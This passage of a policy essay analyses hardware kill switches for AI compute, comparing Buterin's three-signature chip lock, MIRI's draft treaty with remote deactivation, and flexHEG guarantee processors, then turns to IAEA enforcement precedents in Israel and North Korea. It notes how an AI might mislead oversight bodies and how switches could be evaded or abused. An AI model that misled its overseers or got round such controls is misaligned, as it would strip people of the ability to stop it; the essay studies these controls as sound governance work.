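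The figure for two of three is, if anything, too high, because it counts every year in which two bodies wrongly refuse to sign, while the chips stop only if both refuse in the same week. If each refusal lasted a single week, the chance of that would fall to about 0.002%. If a body refused for months or lost its key, the chance would rise back towards 0.12%.

Requiring all three signatures instead of two makes sense only if emergencies are likely enough, and missing one is bad enough, to justify the extra wrongful stops. Suppose the chance of an emergency is 1% a year. Over a thousand years, requiring the third signature would cause about 57 more wrongful stops and prevent about one failure to stop. To justify that, a failure would have to be nearly 60 times as bad as a wrongful stop. Anyone who fears, as Buterin does, that AI could permanently disempower humanity will think a failure is far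 worse than that, at least if a wrongful stop lasts a week or two. But someone who thinks such an emergency is a thousand times less likely than assumed here will prefer to require only two signatures.

### When the bodies make the same mistake

All these figures are correct only if the bodies err independently. Real bodies would share funders, member states and sources of information. In an emergency they would probably see the same ambiguous evidence from the same AI company and hear from the same governments that a shutdown would wreck the economy. Buterin's list of ways an AI might take over includes persuading people to trust it or to distrust one another, and an AI that could mislead one of the bodies could very likely mislead the others.

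Suppose instead that each body still wrongly signs in 20% of emergencies, but half of those mistakes have a common cause that makes all three sign together. That happens in 10% of emergencies. In the other 90%, the bodies err independently, each with a probability of about 11%, which keeps each body's overall rate at 20%. The chance that all three wrongly sign, which is the failure rate under three of three, rises from 0.8% to 10.1% (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111³), although no single body has become less reliable.

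If half of wrongful refusals also have a common cause, the chance of a wrongful stop under two of three rises from 0.12% to about 1%. Under three of three it falls from 5.9% to 4%, because refusals that would have caused separate stops now tend to coincide and cause only one. This improvement matters little, since the main attraction of unanimity was its low failure rate in an emergency.

So how much the bodies differ from one another matters more than how good each one is. Three respected organisations that depended on the same government for money would offer little more protection than one. Buterin's requirement to include a body without military ties helps somewhat, but a civilian agency and a military alliance can still answer to the same governments.

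### Everyone or no one

Buterin regards the all-or-nothing shutdown as a strength. A law ordering data centres to close could gradually gain exceptions, starting with the armed forces of the country that passed it. With the chip lock, officials have no practical way to grant an exception, because the same signatures keep every machine running. The signing bodies also don't need to know who owns the chips or where they are, so they don't need the inventory that Krawec found hard to compile.

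Buterin prefers this to export controls, which he describes as trusting only one's own side. He also rejects a plan associated with Leopold Aschenbrenner, a writer on AI, in which the United States would race to a decisive lead and then in effect force China to accept limits. He argues that if the world has to restrict anyone, it should restrict everyone equally.

The drawback is that the lock cannot punish one violator alone. If a company trains a model that an international agreement forbids, the three bodies can either ignore it or stop that company's chips along with those of every hospital, bank and rival laboratory that has obeyed the rules. They would not stop every chip over a minor breach, and probably not over a fairly serious one, and the company would know it. The bodies could instead sign only every other week, which would halve everyone's computing time, but those who obeyed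 the rules would still lose as much as the violator. Stopping only the violator would require a targeted shutdown, which other designs attempt.

Buterin's lock is therefore an emergency pause and cannot replace safeguards. The IAEA deals mostly with discrepancies in particular states, such as the uranium traces at Turquzabad, and a global shutdown would not solve such problems. The lock also would not detect when a pause is needed. Buterin imagines a pause after "warning signs" that a nearly superintelligent AI is starting to risk catastrophic damage, but he does not explain who would look for them. He suggests random inspections to verify the scheme, but these would have to include military sites, where governments are least likely to admit inspectors.

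A pause would also leave less computing power for the people preparing for the danger. Buterin wants to use the time to strengthen defences against cyberattacks, engineered diseases and manipulation, and elsewhere in the essay he says present-day AI is one of the tools that speed up such work.

The lock removes favouritism between users, but it lets any of the three bodies use its signature as leverage. A body could threaten to withhold its signature until it received a bigger budget, or until the governments that control it obtained an unrelated concession, such as relief from sanctions. The other two would have no way within the rules to keep the chips running. If only two of the three signatures were required, a second body would also have to withhold its signature to stop the chips.

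The threat's credibility depends on how much the body's backers would lose by carrying it out. A government with a large AI industry would be shutting down its own data centres along with everyone else's, which is a real restraint on the United States and China. A government with few data centres would lose much less. Giving a key to a body dominated by smaller countries, to keep it from the AI powers, would therefore give it to the governments with the least to lose by refusing to sign. A government that had secretly stockpiled unlocked chips would even gain, because a global pause would leave it with more computing power than its rivals.

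Buterin thought the ability to pause would do developers little harm until somebody used it, but that underestimates the effect of a threat. A company deciding whether to spend billions on a data centre would consider the chance that a dispute among three distant organisations might switch it off. Given the numbers above, that chance is about one in seventeen each year.

### Criticism and later statements

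Within days, a user on X objected that it was naive to expect a cut of 90 to 99% without military enforcement, which the user was sure would not happen. According to Coinlive, Buterin agreed that the task was daunting but replied that a hardware lock was less difficult than other ways of pausing. He argued that governments would make the crucial decisions before the dangerous period began, and that a government that wanted to defect would have to spend months preparing to manufacture new hardware instead of secretly flipping a few switches.

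The reply is right about timing. Governments tend to accept limits more readily before they know whom the limits will hurt, and the snapback clause worked formally for much the same reason. But Buterin estimates that making unlocked chips would take months, and a pause would last one or two years. A government that began on the first day might therefore have the chips well before the pause ended, and one that expected a pause could begin earlier. Other governments might notice, since one Taiwanese company does so much of the advanced chipmaking. They would then need a way to make that government stop, and the objector's point about military force would apply again. A government might instead pressure the three bodies to sign, which is quicker than making hardware, though under unanimity it would have to succeed with all three.

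Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, said in September 2026 that a kill switch for AI would not hold up in the long run, according to The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026). Buterin had already conceded this about his own version. He called both liability and the hardware pause temporary measures with gaps, and estimated that a laptop could probably do whatever a supercomputer had been able to do five years earlier. Since he exempts laptops, the pause would stop restricting any given capability after about five years.

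Buterin still supported the idea in December 2025, when the American senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on data centres. Stocktwits' *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call* reports that Buterin recommended building a "pause button" that could cut computing power by the same 90 to 99% if the risks became more acute, rather than slowing AI immediately. As in his original argument, governments would install the means to stop well before they had a reason to use it.

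In his most recent essay, *Contra Scott on SURA*, published on 28 November, Buterin (2026) discusses who should be trusted with advanced AI. He criticises a strategy that the writer Scott Alexander calls "plan C", in which AI companies that care about safety would race ahead of the rest, pause just before reaching dangerous superintelligence, and use their lead to make one system safe before releasing it. Buterin objects that every side in a conflict tends to think it is the good one. He borrows Alexander's older distinction between weapons that work better for the good side, such as reasoned debate, and weapons that work equally well for anyone, such as violence.

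By that standard a chip lock is a weapon of the second kind, since withholding a signature stops the chips whether the motive is malice or a real emergency. But the all-or-nothing design limits what a malicious holder can gain, because the holder cannot switch off a rival's chips without switching off its own. That may be the best argument that the lock is compatible with Buterin's dislike of central power.

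He has since put more emphasis on spreading AI widely. He now favours public access to models, distributed defences, cryptographic checks and cross-border oversight, according to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026). Public access is somewhat at odds with a pause, because anyone could keep running a small enough published model on exempt hardware while the data centres stood idle.

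Another of his suggestions would divide control of the model rather than restrict the chips. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) describes a "transparent sandbox" that would physically split a model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, among several jurisdictions so that no one organisation could easily control the complete set. If running the model required every piece, any jurisdiction could stop it by withholding its own, without shutting down anyone else's chips.

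## Proposals to disable particular chips: the MIRI draft agreement and flexHEG

Two proposals from 2025 would allow one owner's chips to be stopped while everyone else's keep running, which Buterin's lock cannot do. One is a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligent AI. The other is flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), a design that puts a second processor beside each AI chip to check what the chip is doing. The MIRI draft would let the United States and China jointly switch off chips in other countries, but either could block a shutdown of its own chips. The flexHEG designers are warier of giving anyone a switch, and their analysis suggests that an agreement based on verification alone might last longer than one the chips enforce.

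### What the MIRI draft would prohibit

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted fifteen articles, with a commentary on each, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, which they think could take decades. They define artificial superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

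The main limits cap the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. Anyone could train a model with up to 10²² operations without permission. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a government would have to report the run in advance, give supervised access to the code and data, and wait for approval. Training above 10²⁴ would be illegal, with exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars. Further training of existing models would be capped at 10²³. These limits are strict even by the standards of 2025, when training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had already taken about four times the 10²⁴ ceiling.

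Governments would also have 120 days to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into declared, monitored sites. The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Hobbyists could therefore still train small models, but a forbidden training run on unmonitored chips would take a very long time.

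That calculation holds only if AI methods don't improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today could be matched with 10²² in a little over four years. Sixteen unmonitored chips could perform that many operations in a week. So the draft also restricts research into more efficient training and better AI chips. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. This restriction would also take the agreement well beyond the IAEA's model, since the IAEA has no comparable power over physicists.

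### Who finds the facts and who decides

A Coalition Technical Body would do roughly what the IAEA's secretariat does. It would keep the register of chips, review training runs, collect reports from whistleblowers and propose changes to the technical rules. If delay posed a security risk, its Director-General could change the training limits immediately, for up to thirty days.

But governments would do much of the fact-finding themselves. The United States and China would each run a separate verification effort with their own intelligence services, and the technical body would have to pass everything it learned to both, unfiltered. An official who favoured one side would find it hard to hide a discovery from the other.

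Under the MIRI draft, an Executive Council would make the decisions. Its first members would be the United States and China, and it could admit more. The Council would appoint the Director-General, rule on violations and set the budget, which its members would fund. The technical body would therefore rely on money from the two governments it most needed to watch. Scher and colleagues compare the Council to the IAEA's Board of Governors, but the Board has 35 members and no vetoes. The Council is closer to a UN Security Council with only two permanent members, because every active decision it makes needs consensus and each member can also veto decisions by the technical body.

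Some of these vetoes can stop AI work, while others can protect it from inspection. A training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, so either country can stop it by withholding approval, as any of the three bodies could under Buterin's rule. A challenge inspection, a visit to a suspicious site at 24 hours' notice, needs the approval of the whole Council, so either country can block one on its own territory. China could therefore stop an American company's declared training run but could not insist on visiting a building where it suspected the company of running a secret one.

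*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had a 15-member council. The five permanent members of the Security Council had seats but no vetoes, and a majority could order a challenge inspection. Its article on monitoring chips did not mention switching them off remotely. The later version added a remote switch and let each superpower veto its use. It is hard to imagine the United States or China accepting the switch on the earlier terms, since eight other governments might have voted to turn off its data centres.

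### When Article VII would allow a shutdown

Article VII lists methods that the technical body may use to check chips at monitored sites, such as inspectors, cameras and measurements of electricity use. The list also includes equipment that would let the Council disable chips remotely "if compliance cannot be verified". The methods are optional, so the agreement could operate without a kill switch.

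Another paragraph of the same article requires owners to power off chips if the technical body concludes that its methods can't give enough assurance about them. Inspectors or other monitoring must then confirm that the chips stay off. This needs no new hardware, but it depends on the owner complying.

In both cases doubt is enough, without proof of a violation. That resembles the lower standard in Article 19 of Iran's safeguards agreement, but the IAEA's Board took 15 months to act on its finding under that article. Under the MIRI draft, the same kind of finding could idle a data centre within days. That would remove the advantage a government gains by keeping inspectors out, but an honest owner could also lose the use of its chips because the monitoring equipment wasn't good enough.

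If the technical body cannot verify a data centre in a third country, the Council can disable the chips there as long as the United States and China agree. That country has no vote and must take any objection to the same Council. If the data centre is in China, however, China could refuse its consent to a remote shutdown and veto the technical body's decision that the owner must power the chips off. The United States could do the same at home. The switch is therefore no stronger against the two countries that lead in AI than the Security Council was against Syria while Russia protected it.

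The remaining option is force, which the draft describes as a last resort. Article XII lets any member take "protective actions", from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI hardware, if it has credible evidence that somebody is trying to build superintelligence. The Council reviews these actions only afterwards. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American attacks on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent, but caution that precedents show only that states can do something, not that it will work. The Iranian case is hardly encouraging, because the IAEA lost track of the enriched uranium after the attacks. Strikes on data centres could likewise end the monitoring of any surviving chips.

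In its notes on withdrawal, the MIRI draft agreement suggests two kinds of switch that would bind the superpowers. American and Chinese officials could install kill switches in each other's data centres, or new chips could need continuing approval from several governments. The draft leaves both ideas out of its articles, preferring what it calls "minimal deterrence methods".

### What the authors say about authoritarian abuse

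Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse the agreement's measures, such as concentrating AI hardware in fewer places, monitoring training runs and tracking researchers. They answer mainly that the present course is more dangerous. They argue that if the race continues, a private company will probably build superintelligence with little public oversight, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in the world. They add that the American government already conducts extensive surveillance and inspects nuclear plants, and that shared control, narrow powers and openness could reduce the risk of misuse.

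Anyone who shares the paper's estimate of the danger will find this a fairly persuasive defence of the whole agreement. It is a weaker defence of the remote switch, because it compares the agreement with having none, and a version without the switch would also prevent that concentration of power if owners obeyed orders to power off. The paper's list of features open to abuse omits remote deactivation, even though it would let two governments directly shut down a third country's data centres. The other 190 or so governments would also have little reason to regard control by two as shared.

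### A second processor beside the chip

FlexHEG began from a different problem, which is how rival states could trust each other's statements about AI without revealing secrets. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues introduced the design in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the first of three reports for ARIA, a British government agency that funds research. A "guarantee processor" would sit between the AI chip and the outside world, where it could see the data and instructions that pass in and out. It could sign a statement that a model took fewer than a certain number of operations to train, without revealing how many. It could also store rules and stop the chip from breaking them. A sealed enclosure around the chip and processor would have to resist tampering, even by a determined state.

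States would also have to trust whoever makes these parts. The second report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), keeps the processor and the enclosure separate, partly so that different parties can design and manufacture them. The third, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), suggests that two rival blocs could each supply a processor for every device, and that the device could lock if the two processors disagreed. A government could then rely on its own side's processor, but both blocs would still have to trust the enclosure around the mechanism that compares the two.

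### Proof, automatic rules and discretionary shutdown

Aarne and Petrie describe two kinds of comprehensive agreement, along with a discretionary power to shut down chips that could supplement either.

In a verification-only agreement, the chips supply proof that their owners are keeping to the agreed limits, but the hardware doesn't prevent violations. If a state can't or won't supply the proof, the others retaliate, probably by ceasing to observe the limits themselves. Owners always know what they are proving and can refuse. Governments gain no new power to stop anyone's chips, so such an agreement is much like the IAEA's system with better instruments.

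Under automatic rules, the chips block forbidden work, which might include training a model beyond a certain size unless it has passed safety tests. No council has to find an owner guilty first, and no government can suddenly abandon the agreement, because none can rewrite the rules alone. A state with its own chip factories could still leave gradually by making chips without the extra processor.

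Somebody has to write the rules as a computer program, which is difficult because a processor can count operations but can't detect the user's intentions. Petrie and colleagues give the example of searching a computer system for security flaws, where the chip can't distinguish a user who means to repair the flaws from one who means to exploit them.

With discretionary shutdown, an authority can restrict particular chips when it chooses. For example, each chip might need its own licence from the government of the country where it is supposed to operate. This would help with what Aarne and Petrie call the "missing chips problem", in which a government that wanted a secret data centre could claim that some of its chips were lost, and nobody could prove otherwise. Refusing licences to the missing chips would make the excuse useless, and it is hard to see how a general rule written in advance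 could do the same.

But the authority would also gain considerable power over individual users. Aarne and Petrie suggest two ways to limit it. A chip could run only if it was close enough to an approved server, so the authority could cut off an area but not a single owner within it. Or a chip could accept a licence from any one of several major states (a one-of-n signature threshold), so that all of them would have to refuse before it stopped. This second arrangement would protect an unpopular company from a hostile government, but it would work just as well for a dangerous company that one of the states was willing to license.

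Automatic rules are not always neutral. Aarne and Petrie point out that a coalition could write a rule slowing down a type of chip or model used mostly by one country. Such a rule would in effect be a targeted shutdown. The advantage of automatic rules over case-by-case decisions therefore depends on who can change the rules.

| Design | What stops a chip | Who can prevent the stop | Can it single out an owner? |
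|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly signatures (Buterin) | One of three bodies refuses to sign | Nobody, within the rules | No |
| MIRI draft, compulsory power-off | The technical body lacks assurance and the owner obeys | The United States or China | Yes |
| MIRI draft, remote switch | The Council agrees to disable it | The United States or China | Yes |
| FlexHEG, verification only | Nothing in the hardware | Not applicable | No |
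| FlexHEG, automatic rules | The work breaks a rule | Any state whose signature new rules need | Only through a rule about a type of chip or model |
| FlexHEG, discretionary licences | The authority refuses a licence | Any licensing state, if one licence is enough | Yes |

### Who controls the rules

Aarne and Petrie propose that every change to the rules should need signatures from all the "approvers". These would be a small group of major states or blocs whose public keys go into the processor during assembly. Any approver could then block a rule aimed at its own industry, but the approver least worried about AI would decide how strict the rules can be. Smaller states might share one seat.

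Requiring only k of n votes to pass a change would be faster, but a state would be safe only if it could block a change by itself. That takes n − k + 1 votes, or 34 out of 100 if the threshold is 67. Aarne and Petrie give the number as n − k, which is one too few. They expect major states to insist on having enough votes to block a change alone, which would again give each of them a veto.

Each update would also expire, perhaps after three months, and the processor would then lock the chip until the owner installed the next one. This would stop owners from staying on older, looser rules. By itself, expiry would also let any one approver stop every chip by refusing to approve the next update, as each of Buterin's three bodies could.

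Aarne and Petrie avoid this problem by using two thresholds. Changing the rules requires every approver's signature, but extending the current rules requires fewer, perhaps only one. If there are three approvers and an extension needs one signature, the chips stop only if all three refuse. If it needs two, any two approvers can stop the chips by refusing, and they could use that threat to extract concessions from the third.

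A low threshold for extensions could let an approver agree to stricter rules and then quietly extend the old ones for its own data centres. Aarne and Petrie suggest having chips prove which version they are running and having approvers sign with devices that cannot produce two conflicting updates. They leave the details to later research.

The two thresholds also make flexHEG a poor way to stop chips in an emergency. If the current rules permit something that turns out to be dangerous, any approver can block a new rule, and a single approver may be able to keep the old ones in force. When governments disagree, this version of flexHEG leaves the chips running, whereas Buterin's lock stops them. Aarne and Petrie mention the opposite view, that development with consequences for everyone should stop unless all the major powers consent. They think this would be more practical if it applied only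 to chips used for AI research, while hospitals and businesses could keep running existing models.

A baseline ruleset would make hold-up threats less frightening. When an update expired, the chip would fall back on a permanent set of basic permissions instead of locking completely. Small clusters could run anything, and models previously judged safe could keep running. Aarne and Petrie compare the ruleset to a bill of rights because no later update could take those permissions away. A major state would still object to losing advanced AI research indefinitely.

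The designers could also limit what future rules may contain. The simplest limit is a ratchet, under which rules can only become looser. Users would not have to fear new restrictions, but governments could not tighten the rules in response to new evidence of danger or force owners to repair security faults. They would have to start with very strict rules and relax them over time. A more ambitious limit would forbid rules that favour or harm particular states, but Aarne and Petrie doubt that anyone can define this precisely enough for a chip to apply it.

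Consensus and the two thresholds mainly protect the approvers from one another. Everyone else depends more on the baseline ruleset and the limits on future rules, which are the hardest parts to build. Aarne and Petrie expect that early versions could not include a baseline ruleset. The first flexHEG chips with automatic rules might therefore leave smaller countries and private owners with little protection if the major powers agreed.

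### Would either side cheat?

Aarne and Petrie use a simple game to ask whether two rival powers would keep such an agreement. Each side either cooperates or defects by secretly breaking the rules to get ahead. Once the other side notices a defection, it abandons the agreement too, and both race to develop AI.

Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side, winning the race is worth W, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. The race ends in a catastrophe for both sides with probability p. If it doesn't, the side that defected first wins with probability q. The first defector can therefore expect W(1 − p)q, and the other side W(1 − p)(1 − q).

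Neither side gains by cheating as long as W(1 − p)q is less than 1, or in other words as long as

q < 1 / [W(1 − p)].

If p is greater than 1 − 1/W, the race is so dangerous that even a side sure to win it would do better not to cheat.

In Aarne and Petrie's main example, winning is worth 1.5 times as much as the agreement (W = 1.5), and the chance of catastrophe is 10% (p = 0.1). They base the 10% loosely on a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, whose median answer put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5% or more. An uncontrolled race would presumably be riskier than that. With these values, W(1 − p) is 1.35, so a state keeps the agreement if q, its chance of winning after it cheats, is below 1/1.35, or about 0.74. At a 70% chance of winning, cheating is worth 0.945, less than the agreement's value of 1, so the state keeps the agreement. At 80%, cheating is worth 1.08,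 so it cheats. If the other side would find out almost at once, q is close to 0.5 and cheating is worth only about 0.675.

The result depends heavily on how much a state wants to win. If winning is worth twice as much as the agreement, the limit on q drops from 0.74 to 0.56, and even a small head start makes cheating worthwhile. The chance of catastrophe would have to rise to about one in three to bring the limit back to 0.75.

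The same calculation applies to a state deciding whether to join. Aarne and Petrie write that a country with an 80% chance of winning might still find joining worthwhile, but with the values in their example it would not, because staying out would be worth 1.08 and joining would be worth 1. The country would need to put the chance of catastrophe above about 17%, or receive concessions that made the agreement worth more to it.

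They conclude that a verification-only agreement would probably be more stable than one with automatic rules. When a state discovers cheating under a verification-only agreement, it can respond immediately because its own chips don't restrict it. Under automatic rules, a state that had found a way around them would be racing against a rival whose chips still followed the rules. It could also refuse to sign new rules that would release the rival. If this raised q to 0.85, cheating would be worth about 1.15. This is a serious argument against putting enforcement in the chips, because enforcement that binds every state except the cheat would leave the others worse off than having no enforcement in the chips.

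If a verification-only agreement collapsed, a dangerous race could follow very quickly, because everybody would still own unrestricted chips. If breaking the rules for a few hours were enough to gain a decisive advantage, proof of the violation would arrive too late, and only automatically enforced rules would help. In April 2025 Aarne and Petrie did not find that scenario particularly plausible.

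The comparison may be somewhat unfair to automatic rules, because it assumes that the cheat has already evaded them. Suppose that an attempt succeeds with probability s, and that a failed attempt is detected, ends the agreement and starts an even race. With the numbers above, trying is worth 1.1475s + 0.675(1 − s), which exceeds 1 only if s is above about 69%. Strong hardware would then make automatic rules quite stable. But if failed attempts went undetected, they would carry no penalty and states would have every reason to keep trying, so even chips that enforce their own rules need inspectors.

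Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that the game is crude. It treats defeat by a rival as no better than human extinction. If defeat is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the limit on q in the main example falls from 0.74 to 0.68, which makes cheating somewhat more tempting. The game also leaves out the many steps between full cooperation and open defection, such as refusing one inspection. And it implies that if the danger is high enough, no state would cheat, however far ahead it was. Aarne and Petrie call this unrealistic, because a state with a large lead could use some of it to make its own AI safer.

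The game does not model discretionary shutdown, but it gives some idea of the effect. If a state can switch off a cheater's chips, cheating is less likely to bring victory. But a state that holds such a switch could also begin the race by using it, with q close to 1. Mutual kill switches like those in MIRI's notes might deter both sides, since each could retaliate, provided neither believed it could disable the other's switch first.

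### What exists at the end of 2026

None of the remote switches or rule-enforcing chips is ready for use between rival states. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 mechanisms in April on a scale from deployable to speculative. It rated physical inspections as deployable and software that checks a chip's location as close to deployable. Hardware off-switches and flexHEG still needed research and had no working prototypes. Schemes that require several governments to sign before a training run were speculative, partly because nobody had settled what should happen when a signatory doesn't respond. Ansari rated remote disabling as needing research technically and as speculative politically, because many states would reject a switch that gave someone else so much leverage.

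*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (July 2026) likewise describes enforcement mechanisms as mostly policy proposals, not designs engineers could build. It proposes controls that would slow a chip to varying degrees, whereas most earlier designs only allow or block its work.

Some components are more developed. Ansari describes a circuit design that spreads thousands of small blocks across a chip. Each block stops working if its authorisation runs out, and ten thousand of them would take up less than 1% of an H100. Another design would cut a chip's performance to 1% of normal when its licence expired. Intel already sells a product that unlocks processor features in a similar way.

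On 30 November, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States must prove where they keep the Nvidia data-centre chips they rent out, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*. Here a manufacturer is imposing verification without a treaty. The hardware "kill switch" that Lacsina (2026) reported in September, in *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue*, instead quarantines AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) when they cross security boundaries.

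Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, and that the new chips would need another four years to spread widely enough. A programme that began in January 2027 would therefore finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Scher and colleagues expect development to take two to five years but think engineers could then refit existing chips in one or two years, if governments had already located them. On that estimate, the same programme would finish in 2030 at the earliest. Until then, Article VII would rely on inspectors and an owner willing to turn off the power, an arrangement much closer to the IAEA's than to a kill switch.

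Ansari argues that treaty hardware should meet the IAEA's standard, under which equipment must reliably show tampering but doesn't have to be impossible to break. That is sensible for verification, because a broken seal gives other governments evidence they can act on, but it isn't enough for a kill switch. A state that disables the switch still has working chips even if it is caught, and other governments still have to agree on a response.

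## When nuclear inspectors did more than report: Israel, North Korea and Iraq

The few times nuclear inspection went beyond reporting are the closest evidence of how states might react to a kill switch. The IAEA's members cut off aid to Israel in 1981 and to North Korea in 1994, and neither government gave in. In Iraq after 1991, inspectors removed or destroyed most of the weapons equipment they found. But Iraq had just lost a war, and American intelligence used one of the inspection bodies to spy on it.

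### Israel: an aid cut and a disputed vote

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, a research reactor near Baghdad that was under IAEA safeguards. Israel said it was certain that Iraq was about to produce nuclear bombs. The IAEA's Board condemned the attack on 12 June. A week later the Security Council also condemned it in resolution 487 and called on Israel to accept safeguards on its own nuclear plants, but imposed no sanctions.

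The General Conference penalised Israel on 26 September. Its resolution, the IAEA's *Military Attack on Iraqi Nuclear Research Centre and Its Implications* (1981), immediately stopped all technical assistance to Israel and gave it a year to comply with resolution 487 or face a debate on suspending its membership rights. The vote was 51 to 8 with 27 abstentions, according to the IAEA's *Record of the Two Hundred and Thirty-Seventh Plenary Meeting* (1982). Syria called this the weakest response imaginable, while the United States considered the aid cut contrary to the Statute.

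Nobody accused Israel of breaking a safeguards agreement of its own. Suspension requires persistent violation, and a single raid was hard to describe that way. Membership also doesn't oblige a state to put all its plants under safeguards. Britain, speaking for the European Community, condemned the raid but argued that enforcing Security Council resolutions was not the agency's job. Iraq replied a year later that the Statute required the agency to follow the UN's principles, and that bombing a safeguarded reactor was an attack on safeguards. Iraq had a strong moral case, but its opponents had the better legal reading of the Statute.

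The deadline passed, and on the morning of 24 September 1982 the conference voted on suspending Israel's rights. The motion needed 47 votes, two-thirds of those cast, but got 43, with 27 against and 16 abstentions, according to the IAEA's *Record of the Two Hundred and Forty-Fifth Plenary Meeting* (1983).

That afternoon Iraq asked the conference to reject the credentials of Israel's delegates, the papers showing that they spoke for their government. This required only a simple majority. The vote was 40 to 40, so the proposal failed. Then the delegate from Madagascar said he had been in the room during the vote and wished to add a yes. The head of the agency's legal division advised counting it, and the conference president agreed. The United States appealed against the president's ruling and lost by 37 votes to 40, so the proposal passed by 41 to 40. The conference then passed the amended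 resolution by 41 to 39, with 5 abstentions. The IAEA's *Record of the Two Hundred and Forty-Sixth Plenary Meeting* (1983) contains the full sequence.

The American delegate had objected that shutting out a delegation amounted to suspending a member, which required a two-thirds majority. His objection was reasonable, and the same problem can arise with signature thresholds. If eight of nine key-holders must approve a command to stop a country's chips, but any five of them can replace a holder who refuses, then five are enough to get the command approved.

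The rejection had almost no practical effect. The Christian Science Monitor's *US tries to get back into UN's anti-A-bomb agency* explains that it came with only an hour of the conference left, after Israel had taken part in the rest, and lapsed when the conference ended. Israel remained an IAEA member throughout.

The American response was much bigger. The American, British and Italian delegations walked out, and the United States suspended its participation in the agency and stopped paying its contributions. A State Department report of December 1981, held by the National Security Archive (1981), had already said that suspending Israel would force the United States to leave the conference and reassess its role. American officials worried less about the IAEA than about a campaign to push Israel out of the whole UN system.

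By February 1983 the United States owed the agency $14.5 million. The agency could keep operating until November, but a long delay would have forced cutbacks and slowed inspections. American laboratories also did much of the research on better safeguards, and their teams faced reassignment if no money arrived by April. So the retaliation threatened the inspectors' work, although they had no part in the vote.

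Congress had made the first $10 million conditional on the Board certifying that Israel could participate fully as a member. Israel had never stopped being a member, so the difficulty was finding wording that would satisfy the senator behind the condition. One ambassador from a developing country told The Christian Science Monitor that Hans Blix, then the Director General, could write a letter, but that the Board would never formally vote in Israel's favour. President Reagan decided to end the boycott that month, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (5)* (1983).

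In October 1983 Iran proposed rejecting Israel's credentials again. The United States said it would suspend its participation if they were rejected, and the Nordic countries moved that the conference take no action on the proposal. The IAEA's *Record of the Two Hundred and Fifty-Sixth Plenary Meeting* (1984) gives the result as 52 to 24 in favour of the Nordic motion, with 7 abstentions. Nigeria, which had voted against Israel's credentials in 1982, supported the motion on what it called purely procedural grounds. The American threat almost certainly mattered, because the United States was the agency's largest contributor, but it was probably not the only reason for the change.

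The aid cut lasted much longer, until 23 September 1994, when the conference ended it through the IAEA's *Restoration of Technical Assistance to Israel* (1994). The conference president cited the Middle East peace process and did not mention any concession by Israel on safeguards. According to the IAEA's *Record of the Tenth Plenary Meeting* (1994), Jordan's delegate asked whether Israel had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, declared its whole nuclear programme or promised not to destroy other countries' plants. After 13 years, the penalty had not led Israel to join the treaty or accept safeguards on all its plants, perhaps because Israel had little need of the aid. In 1981 it had described itself as a country that gave nuclear assistance to others.

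### North Korea: the missing plutonium and the June 1994 penalty

North Korea's case did begin with inspectors finding something wrong. In 1992 the country gave the IAEA its first list of nuclear material and said it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from used reactor fuel, all in one operation in 1990.

The inspectors could check this because plutonium-241, one form of plutonium, slowly decays into americium. Separating plutonium from fuel removes the americium, which then builds up again at a known rate, so the amount in a sample shows roughly when the plutonium was separated. The samples pointed to several separations over a few years, so North Korea might have had kilograms of plutonium rather than grams.

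More separation would have left more waste, and the agency suspected that two sites held some of it. Inspectors briefly visited one in September 1992 and saw what appeared to be a one-storey building under military control. The IAEA later received information that the building had another level below ground. The other site was covered with earth and landscaped that autumn. On 9 February 1993 Blix requested a special inspection, which can include places a state hasn't declared. North Korea offered to keep talking but refused access to the sites, according to a document sent to the United Nations.

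On 12 March, before anyone had imposed a penalty, North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice. On 1 April the Board found the country in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council. This was less than two months after the request that North Korea had refused, far quicker than in either Iranian case. On 11 May the Council asked North Korea to reconsider but imposed no sanctions. After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, one day before it would have taken effect.

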